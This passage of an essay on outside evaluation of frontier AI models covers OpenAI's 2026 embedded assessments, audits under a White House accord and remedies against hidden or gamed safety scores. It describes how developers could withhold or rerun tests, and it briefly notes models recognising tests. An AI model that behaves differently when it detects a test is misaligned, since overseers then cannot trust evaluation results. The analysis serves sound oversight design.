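Suppose six companies would join if they could leave silently, but two would leave after reading a bad report. If METR announced the participants on the first day, those two might never join. The public would read about four companies either way, but with the silent exit, the other two at least receive a private warning they can act on. However, readers of the public report may assume that the four that stayed are typical of all six.

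METR could have kept most of the benefit by publishing the number of companies that left without naming them. Readers who knew that two of six companies had withdrawn would see that the remaining four may be a favourable sample. With so few companies, readers might guess which two had left, so publishing the number would probably still discourage some companies from joining, though fewer than publishing the names would.

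### The embedded assessments of November 2026

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November 2026 that four outside organisations would examine the company's models and safeguards. They were Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access".

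Critics found the terms much narrower. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with other employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. She told NPR that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

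Limits on access can leave an assessment without a result. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported that Nightingale researchers warned Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Readers would then need to know that the developer had caused the missing result.

The agreements do better on this point than METR's pilot did. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which allow Apollo to list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it can't ask for a finding to be redacted merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something,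 Apollo can report the refusal.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar rights for a six-week study of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce can request more access during the study, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Much like a tool's record of a withheld score, this disclosure lets readers see who refused and when, so they don't have to guess what a silence means.

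One restriction works against this. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results for such models. Buyers and the public won't be able to tell from the final report whether Transluce found nothing wrong with that model or found something serious. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them.

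Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace, but the prospect of future access may matter more than money. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement on the second. Transluce won't necessarily soften its findings as a result, but readers should therefore give more weight to a published list of refused requests than to a general assurance of independence.

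The assessors also differ in whom they serve. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. It's fine for a developer to hire experts to find faults, but a buyer can't assume there is no bad news just because a contractor hasn't reported any.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that it is "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation. *White House says AI labs will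 hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews.

AI companies will hire the auditors who judge them, as bond issuers hire rating agencies. Companies also hire their financial auditors, but the Securities and Exchange Commission refuses accounts on which the auditor has declined to give an opinion. By contrast, a voluntary accord gives no regulator the power to refuse an AI audit that reached no conclusion.

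The companies will also choose their auditors before the control standards are due, so an auditor who wants to stay independent should settle in the contract what happens if evidence is missing. The contract should let the auditor publish "no opinion" with the reason, and should stop the company from replacing the auditor without disclosing that the auditor was about to do so. Otherwise, a company could change auditors until one gave an opinion, just as a developer can change tools until one produces a score.

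### Remedies, and how developers could get round them

The most direct remedy for hidden scores is for the evaluator to register each test publicly before the model receives its first request. Buyers then know that a result is due, and the developer can't later claim that nobody ran the test. If the evaluator keeps the requests secret, a developer can't rehearse on them in private and register only when it expects a good score. Registering a test automatically whenever a developer releases a model also keeps the developer from choosing when to register.

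The evaluator should publish every attempt. A score from a fifth attempt, after four that failed a gate, deserves less trust than one from a first attempt, and readers can judge this only if they see all five. The evaluator should also decide in advance that the first run to pass every gate counts, and that a failed run can be repeated only after someone has identified and repaired the fault. These rules would stop a developer from rerunning a test in the hope that a gate will miss a fault. They can't cover tests that the developer runs on its own machines or commissions from another evaluator under a confidentiality agreement.

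A full list of attempts can be unfair to a developer whose evaluator has an unreliable grader, so the list should give a cause for each failure. The cause of a single failure is often unclear, because an overloaded server and a deliberate limit on requests both produce timeouts. A pattern of failures is more informative. If timeouts spoil 4% of runs across the industry and runs are independent, the chance that four or more of a developer's ten runs are spoiled is less than 1 in 2,000. That result would justify an investigation, but it wouldn't prove sabotage, because one slow data centre could spoil all four runs.

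The evaluator is poorly placed to decide who was at fault for a missing score, because blaming itself is embarrassing and it may lose future access if it blames the developer. Transluce can take disputes with OpenAI to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is independent of management but still part of OpenAI's structure. Buyers would find an outside panel more convincing. Sometimes nobody will be at fault. For example, a developer may not have intended its model to recognise every test, although only the developer can change the model's training or let outsiders examine its internals.

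An outside reviewer could also check whether an evaluator withholds scores selectively. The evaluator would seal the provisional score from each withheld run, and the reviewer would later compare these with the published scores. Suppose an evaluator withheld 30 of 100 runs with an unsafe rate above the buyer's limit, but only 5 of 100 with a rate below it. A rule that is stricter about reassuring results should usually withhold a larger share of the runs below the limit. The reviewer would still have to rule out an innocent cause, such as a grader that fails more often on unsafe answers.

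A deadline stops "withheld pending repair" from becoming permanent. For example, a rule could require the evaluator to publish, after 60 days, either a valid score or a final statement that the test produced none, with the cause. Leading developers replace their models within months, so a model could be replaced before a much longer deadline arrived. But too short a deadline encourages the evaluator to accept a poor repair.

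Bad findings also need a deadline for publication. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but a developer could postpone bad news indefinitely if the delay had no end date. The evaluator can announce that it has found a flaw, and when it will release the details, without revealing how to exploit it.

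Finally, buyers can write a discount for missing scores into their contracts. Suppose a contract worth $1 million a year gives the buyer a 10% discount if the model's unsafe rate is above an agreed limit. If a missing score carries no discount, a developer that expects a bad result gains $100,000 by stopping the test from producing a score. The contract should therefore take at least $100,000 off the price when the developer causes the failure. If investigators can prove the cause only 80% of the time, the discount has to be $125,000 to remove the gain, since 80% of $125,000 is $100,000. If they can prove it only 20% of the time, the discount has to be $500,000, and few developers would sign a contract in which one mistaken finding could cost them half the revenue. Good logs are therefore more useful than a large penalty, because they make the cause easier to prove.

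An evaluator that is paid only when it delivers a score has a reason never to withhold one. Paying the same fee either way removes that reason, but a lazy evaluator could then give up at the first difficulty, so the buyer should ask how often it withholds scores for runs known to be sound. Making the evaluator repeat failed tests at its own expense seems fair when its grader broke, but this again rewards it for reporting a doubtful score. The buyer should probably pay for the first repeat, because the expense is small compared with the harm of deploying a dangerous model because of a false score.
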